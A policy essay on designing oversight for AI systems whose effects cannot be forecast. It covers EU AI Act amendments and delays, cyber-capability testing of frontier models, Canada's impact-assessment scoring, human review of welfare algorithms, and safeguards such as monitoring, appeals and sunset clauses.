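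No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for one, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and other groups. Its safety chapter lists cyberattacks among the risks that developers must always assess. The chapter also asks developers to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, which gives the Commission private forecasts that it can compare with events. The code is easier to revise than a law but has less legal force, because a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

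For high-risk systems, much of the evidence for revisions should come from providers, who must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Flexible plans may suit individual companies better, but if each counts different things, officials will have trouble adding up the results.

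When the Act's built-in methods are too narrow, lawmakers have to amend it. In 2026 they added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, citing "technological and societal developments" since the original Act. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers a system if its provider intends it to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

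An app called DeepNude produced fake nude pictures of women in 2019, almost two years before the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers could have known about this use, though perhaps not how common it would become. The revised rule also covers a general-purpose image generator whose provider never intended the harm, which the original list could not do.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The same amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The postponed requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. They also include the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that many public bodies must make before using such a system.

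| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

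In their official reasons for the delay, the European Parliament and Council blamed late standards and late national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They said keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs and endangered the rules' introduction. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

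Officials could foresee this without a theory of AI by comparing the calendar with the standards bodies' progress. By August 2025 they knew that both deadlines had passed, and the Commission proposed the postponement that November. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, records that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Companies would have had to comply with the Annex III rules six days later. A company that had prepared on time had spent money on requirements that its slower competitors could now ignore for another 16 months.

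The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, to give businesses certainty. This makes planning easier, but the timetable again depends on a forecast of when the standards will be ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, but people who want stricter rules could make the same complaint. More time is a sensible remedy for unfinished standards, but it does nothing to improve the list of high-risk uses. It also delays evidence that could improve the list, because providers' duties to monitor their systems and report incidents depend on the high-risk classification,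 and few of those reports can arrive before that classification applies.

The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for existing systems. If a provider has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is based on the assumption that an unchanged design has unchanged effects. The measured bias of Amsterdam's fraud model reversed between the test and the pilot, even though the city was using the same corrected model, so this assumption is unsafe.

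Another change would help a city in Amsterdam's position. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, under the same safeguards. These organisations hold the records of real applicants, where a bias the developer missed may first appear.

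Despite the postponement, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, including new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The EU therefore began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which it had added late, before the high-risk rules central to the original proposal.

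### Measuring what models can do

Governments can test a finished model instead of predicting its abilities from its training. The UK government's AI Security Institute does this for advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest simulated computer network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

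The simulation had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not show how they would do against a well-defended company. Still, it shows that a test can give little warning. An official who looked only at this network would have seen a model fail every time and later models succeed every time, with no scores in between to help predict when models would start succeeding.

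The institute also had an easier network, which a model first beat in April 2026, seven or eight months before the institute reported success on the hardest one. That is enough time to warn companies and restrict access to a model. It would be barely enough to amend the AI Act through a delegated act, because Parliament and the Council can spend up to six months examining one after the Commission has written it.

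The model that beat the easier network was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

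An error of seven months is modest compared with the errors in some other forecasts. Extending the trend would have predicted the same ability by about the end of the year. The trend was useful for deciding whether to prepare, but a plan timed to the predicted date would have been late. Officials can allow for this by preparing a year or so early, though one surprise is too little evidence to show how large the margin should be, and the next model might be further ahead of the trend or behind it.

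Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-3 got 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Once several models are near that ceiling, the exam no longer shows which is better or how fast they are improving.

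This is a particular problem for safety, because developers often use a model's failures as reassurance. If a model cannot complete a hard task in testing, they can argue that it is unlikely to do something harder in real use. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that tests that can support this argument are becoming scarce. After December 2026, the British institute's hardest network could no longer provide such reassurance about the strongest models. A harder one would take time to build, and in the meantime officials would know that the models had passed the old limit but not by how much. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, which are harder to exhaust. However, a regulator would find it difficult to interpret a model's failure on such a problem, since there may be no solution that anyone can find.

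Kaplan discusses a measure with a smoother scale. During initial training, a language model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next).

A model's loss is 0.69 if it always gives the right piece a probability of one-half, and 0.29 if it always gives it three-quarters. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

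Loss changes gradually, so it could give more warning than a pass-or-fail test. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only the initial stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in the abilities regulators most need to know about.

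## How to design oversight when effects cannot be forecast

The EU wrote its AI Act without knowing how general-purpose models would develop. Some scholars think lawmakers usually lack this kind of knowledge, but they disagree about what lawmakers should do. Dickinson, an American law professor, uses Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge to oppose most laws aimed at particular technologies. Kolt and colleagues think officials should act earlier than they do now and on less evidence.

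Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the local, fast-changing information a detailed rule needs, and that two other problems make early rules worse. Large technology companies are better organised than the public, so they are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Making rules has also become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating old ones. Dickinson would instead rely on general law, such as compensation for harm, contract, due process and criminal penalties, and keep new law "rare, modest, and general". Courts apply general law after something has gone wrong, when the parties can bring evidence of what happened, so a judge has less to predict than a legislator.

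Kolt and colleagues propose three principles. Officials should have the powers and money to intervene early, on a scale that matches the system's reach. They should keep looking for evidence and revise their rules as it comes in. Where harm could spread quickly, they should accept a lower standard of proof, for example by tightening a safety standard based on interim test results. Kolt and colleagues call this "satisficing", a word they borrow from Simon, and compare it to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is.

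### When waiting costs more than acting

The case for acting early depends on how the harms from delay and from early action grow. Kolt and colleagues expect the harm from delay to multiply in a system where faults spread, while the harm from early action grows only by addition.

Suppose early tests suggest a fault in a widely used system, and investigators need n months to find out whether it is real. If it is, the damage starts at £1 million and doubles every month until someone intervenes. Precautions that would prevent the damage cost £2 million a month. If p is the chance that the fault is real, acting early is cheaper on average when

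p × 2ⁿ > 2n, with both sides in millions of pounds.

| Months until the evidence is in | Cost of precautions | Damage if the fault is real | Acting early is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £6m | £8m | 75% |
| 6 | £12m | £64m | 19% |
| 9 | £18m | £512m | 3.5% |

With a nine-month wait, officials should act even if they think the fault is probably a false alarm. But if the damage grew by only £1 million a month, it would reach £10 million after nine months, and spending £18 million on precautions would be a waste even if the fault were certain.

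Officials therefore have to judge early on whether harm will multiply, which is itself a forecast. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely a system connects to others. That is easier than predicting a particular failure, but many public systems would not count as closely connected. Robodebt's harm grew roughly in line with the number of reviews. In the 2010 stock market crash, selling triggered more selling within minutes, too fast for any official to weigh the evidence.

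The argument also assumes that the precautions work and that their costs add up without compounding. Dickinson disputes the second assumption, because an early rule may lock in a poor design or protect established companies, and those losses can compound too. Suppose a useful product worth £100 million a year would grow by 20 per cent annually, and a rule slows that to 15 per cent. After ten years the product is worth £405 million a year instead of £619 million.

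Dickinson's approach instead assumes that victims can find out that software harmed them, that they can afford a court case, and that money can repair the damage. New York's rejected job applicants seldom can find out. Robodebt complicates the arguments on both sides. A 1991 social security law was enough to make the scheme unlawful without a statute on algorithms, yet the scheme ran for four years before the government's own lawyers settled the question of its legality.

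Restraint also means something different for a government that runs its own systems. A legislature can decline to regulate a company's product and let courts deal with the consequences, but a benefits ministry that knows little about the effects of its own software can show restraint only by using less of it or introducing it more slowly.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Dickinson emphasises the early ignorance, while Kolt and colleagues emphasise the later loss of control.

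Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to prefer options that would let them discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. An official following this advice would ask how much a safeguard depends on correct predictions. Some widely used safeguards depend on them heavily.

### Canada's scored forecast

Officials need more foresight for an impact assessment than for most safeguards, because they complete it before anyone has used the system. Canada's federal government has required one for new automated decision systems since April 2020, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. In the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about effects on people, the economy and the environment up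 to 52. The remaining questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

The share of the 169 points determines the impact level:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

The level determines which precautions the department must take. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Levels III and IV require people to be involved at specific points and a person to make the final decision.

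Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risks, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points, which means 62 or more, gets 15 per cent taken off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, is at Level III and stays there if its safeguards earn 61 points. One more point, which an extra consultation could provide, lowers its score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and moves it to Level II, where the rule about a human making the final decision no longer applies.

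Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer when the department knows less about it. For example, if a system would score 88 points but officials cannot answer the questions that account for eight of those points, it scores 80 and drops from Level III to Level II.

Canada has partial remedies for this. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, when they should know more. They must then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The official guidance describes risks as "difficult to fully anticipate during the development of a system". *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that since 2023 departments have also had to publish the assessment and any peer review findings before launch, which lets outsiders challenge answers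 that suit the department.

Little evidence exists on the quality of these assessments. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, which gave officials no room to elaborate. It contained little about why the system might cause harm and did not record how the designers expected the system to behave, so nobody can later show that those expectations were wrong.

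The government revised the directive and the tool in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the changes as more detailed questions about systems and their effects, more space for explanations, stronger testing and monitoring, and more accountability for senior officials. The older text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to review and update their assessments, and now they must also approve them. The extra space for explanations answers part of the 2023 criticism if officials use it to make claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

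Officials interviewed in 2024 for the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* thought that teams with mixed expertise produced better assessments. This is plausible, but these officials run the process themselves. Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the requirement took effect, and nearly half came from the immigration department (World Privacy Forum, 2024). As with New York's bias audits, it is hard to judge compliance from this count without knowing how many systems needed an assessment.

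A low risk score removes most checks. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload records 30 risk points and Level I, which requires no peer review or public notice. The low score may be right, because officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But that safeguard works only for clients who realise they should ask, and New Zealand's experience suggests that the order in which staff reach files can matter a great deal.

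Canada's published assessments could be more useful as a record than as a forecast. Researchers could compare the early ones with the complaints, appeals and errors that followed, and check whether Level III systems did more harm than Level I systems.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Canada's rule for its riskiest systems rests on the prediction that whoever makes the final decision will notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green tested that prediction against the evidence. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that staff could depart from its advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

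Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies expect. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is and often override it in the wrong cases. The policies can also make matters worse, because an agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the person in charge of the decision, and that person takes the blame when the system fails. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

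Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that staff simply obey the computer. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not do this, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful.

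In a 2024 study for the European Commission's research centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues gave about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations on hiring and lending. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The two studies are reasonably consistent. Reviewers may not trust a machine more than they would a colleague, but they also cannot easily tell good advice from bad when they see one case at a time.

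An agency can test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. This takes some staff time, and the agency has to make sure that no planted mistake harms a real client. Volume also matters, because a reviewer who handles 100 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each. Kolt and colleagues think that manual checks may fail at large scale and that automated checks may become necessary despite their faults. But the agency would then have to predict the errors of a second system.

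Even a perfect reviewer cannot detect some kinds of bias. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, and the same number in each are receiving the wrong amount. A model picks 200 people from the first group for review and 100 from the second, and 30 per cent of those picked in each group have an error. Even if staff decide every case correctly, they put 140 people in the first group through a needless review, compared with 70 in the second. Their records also show twice as many errors in the first group, which could lead the next version of the model to pick even more people from it.

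### Britain's live test

The British government has given the same assurance about a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are unemployed or on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, described a limited live test of the model to Parliament in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warned the model could disadvantage some claimants. Staff who decide individual cases will not be able to tell if the model selects some groups too often.

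Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check claims that the department thinks may be incorrect, are not new. According to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide by the anti-poverty charity CPAG, the department expected to find something wrong in about 30 per cent of them throughout the programme. A constant rate is a bold assumption if staff start with the most suspicious claims, since later ones should contain fewer errors. The forecast of total savings has held up better. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts them at £581 million, against £525 million expected. This total does not show whether a model would choose claims more accurately than the existing method.

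Figures on fairness have been difficult to get. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave no rates and said that the department did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That answer is compatible with the test announced a month later, because a review of a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation.

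The department could learn from an older model. People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* recounts how fraudsters exploited the online service soon after it opened. Auditors later reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department responded with new controls, including a machine-learning model that scores requests for advances before payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was trained on past cases with known outcomes. Staff examine the riskiest requests.

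The DWP told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected, or at most about £710 per request. It added that its controls as a whole had indirectly prevented a much larger amount of fraud. This may be right, since fraudsters who expect checks may not apply. But the department introduced several controls around the same time, so no one can tell from the fall in fraud how much the model contributed.

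A randomised introduction would have answered that question. The department could have used the model for a random half of requests and the older controls for the rest, then compared losses and wrongful refusals. For the new model, it could compare the claims it selects with claims chosen at random and claims chosen by the old method. The random sample matters most, because it shows how many errors occur among people rated low-risk and whether the model's risk ratings are fair to each group.

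Suppose staff find errors in 30 per cent of 1,000 claims chosen by the old method and in 36 per cent of 1,000 chosen by the model. The margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. But if a minority makes up 5 per cent of each sample, each sample includes only 50 of its members, and the margin for them is about 18 points. A limited test can therefore show that a model saves money long before it can show that the model treats small groups fairly. Officials could review extra claims from those groups, but that would intrude more on the people they are trying to protect.

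A random review also burdens people who have given no cause for suspicion. The department can reduce this burden by using information it already holds and by continuing payments until the review ends. Testing still takes money and time, and ministers often don't want to spend either on a programme they have already announced.

The National Audit Office's October 2026 audit, *DWP's approach to innovation*, found that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) generally pilots and refines new ideas before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including two it had recently cited as examples of AI's promise. Dropping projects that don't work is a good sign, but advertising them before the results are known makes them harder to drop.

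Officials can also report forecasts as results. In December 2025 the DWP (2025) corrected evidence to MPs on its spending against fraud and error. An official had said the department had delivered a return of seven pounds for every pound spent, but this was only the return it had "initially expected". The department corrected the error promptly, but an official who mistakes a forecast for a result has no reason to look for a shortfall.

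### Watching for the wrong number

Agencies can also limit harm after launch, with less need to predict what will go wrong:

| Safeguard | What officials must decide in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which results to count, and what they expect them to be | Staff time and better records |
| Appeal | Who can challenge a decision, and who hears the challenge | Reviewers, and delay in settling cases |
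| Automatic stop | A measurable danger sign and a safe state to return to | Lost work when the alarm is false |
| Expiry date | When the system or rule lapses unless somebody renews it | Uncertainty for people who must plan around it |
| Reversibility | Which staff, records and contracts a return to the old process would need | Keeping spare capacity that may never be useful |

Monitoring works best when officials write down their forecasts, even poor ones. Under the ministry's plan, about 17 of the first 50 replies to New Zealand's benefit reviews would have reported changes, give or take three or four. At the actual rate, about 40 would have, far more than chance could explain. Someone comparing the two numbers could have warned of the problem in the first days, long before the backlog stopped payments.

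The same approach would have caught the missing winter payments. The officials had in effect forecast zero suspensions. Had they recorded that figure and set the software to report any suspension, the first one would have shown that the law and the policy did not match. The records of assumptions that the Robodebt inquiry recommended are also best used this way, because the assumptions can be checked against real cases as they arrive.

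Monitoring fails if nobody collects the relevant data or if the monitor relies on the agency's word. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported that an internal analysis of the DWP's advances model had found significant differences in how it treated groups, including people of different nationalities. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the authority considered published research, sought assurances from the department and took no further action. The assurances may have been sound, but an outsider could judge that much better if the department published selection rates and error rates for each group.

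### When each appeal corrects one case

An appeal requires almost no foresight from officials, because the person affected supplies the missing facts. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) that the DWP tells people when it has made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. The right to a review helps people less when a model only selects them for scrutiny, because a member of staff makes the final decision.

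Appeals are a weak way to discover a systemic fault. Suppose a mistake harms 1,000 people and 3 per cent of them appeal. If 50 offices handle those 30 appeals, most will see one or none, and each may correct its own case without noticing a pattern. People who can least afford the loss are often also the least able to appeal. An agency may also prefer to settle quietly, as Australian officials did when they waived one averaged debt partly to avoid raising the question of averaging.

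Officials would do better to treat a successful appeal as evidence about everyone in the same position. If a reviewer finds that the software misread one type of payslip, staff should find every decision that used that type and correct those too. This can be expensive, but the records already exist, and affected people are easier to count early than after several years.

### Stopping the suspension, not the payment

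Circuit breakers let stock exchanges limit a crash without knowing its cause, and a benefits agency could use the same idea. Choosing what to stop is hard. In New Zealand, the system automatically suspended payments to people who were least able to go without them. A safer rule would have stopped the suspensions whenever a returned form had waited more than, say, ten working days.

The cost of such a rule is modest. If it protected 2,000 people who each received NZ$70 a week, and all of them proved ineligible, two weeks of payments would cost NZ$280,000, some of which the ministry could recover. If most were eligible, the rule would have kept them from losing money through no fault of their own.

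But the stop would not have prevented the missing winter payments, because those suspensions followed the rules even when the queue was short. An automatic stop responds only to danger signs that somebody has thought to measure. Managers may also raise the threshold after a few false alarms, so people whose savings target depends on the system should not be the ones who decide whether to raise it.

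### Expiry dates that renew themselves

An expiry date, or sunset clause, addresses a different part of Collingridge's dilemma. Officials who cannot predict a system's effects can still expect to know more about them in two years. If the legal authority for the system lapses then, its supporters have to make the case for it again with evidence, and the experiment ends unless officials act to renew it.

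Renewal easily becomes routine. According to a letter from SSAC (2026), the advisory committee that examines British benefit rules, ministers removed a sunset clause from regulations on benefit claims and payments that year. Officials explained their reasons, which may have been good, but a clause that they can delete before it takes effect guarantees only a discussion. American regulators came closer to how an expiry date should work when they made the price bands for shares permanent only after their economists had studied the pilot. The Commission's power to update the AI Act, by contrast, renews by default.

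Expiry can also end a useful rule for reasons unrelated to evidence. Rules that a single official can revoke carry a similar risk. Kolt and colleagues point out that a US president can modify or revoke an executive order, and that President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025, about 15 months after President Biden signed it. Companies are less likely to spend money to comply with a rule that may soon disappear. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by tying renewal to a published comparison of the original forecast with the results, and by stating in advance which results would justify ending the rule.

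### Keeping a way back

A system is reversible if the agency can return to its old process without causing further harm. Amsterdam was able to go back when it stopped Smart Check, because its caseworkers could resume the screening. An agency cannot go back if it has dismissed its experienced staff, let its old records decay or changed the law to suit the software.

Contracts can also stop officials from returning to the old process. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that the public sector depends on a few large technology suppliers and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. The report also criticised a projected saving of £45 billion a year from digital services, because officials learn from rosy figures that optimism is rewarded more than honesty. The two problems reinforce each other, since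 a minister who has already counted the savings is unlikely to want to pay for the old process as well.

Keeping the old process available is insurance, and it can be worth buying even when officials do not know what will fail. Suppose it costs £2 million to retain the old team and records for a year, and having no fallback if the new system fails would cost £20 million. Retaining them is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10 per cent. Officials need only a rough idea of how often similar projects fail, which they can get from past projects.

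Returning to the old process does not undo the harm the new one has already caused. Australia refunded Robodebt's victims years later, but could not give back the time they had spent under a false debt. English students who lost university places could not always recover them when the grades changed a few days later. Such harms are a reason to keep the first group small and to delay the consequences for individuals, for instance by continuing a payment while staff check a flag. The agency then has time to find a mistake before it causes a loss that cannot be reversed.
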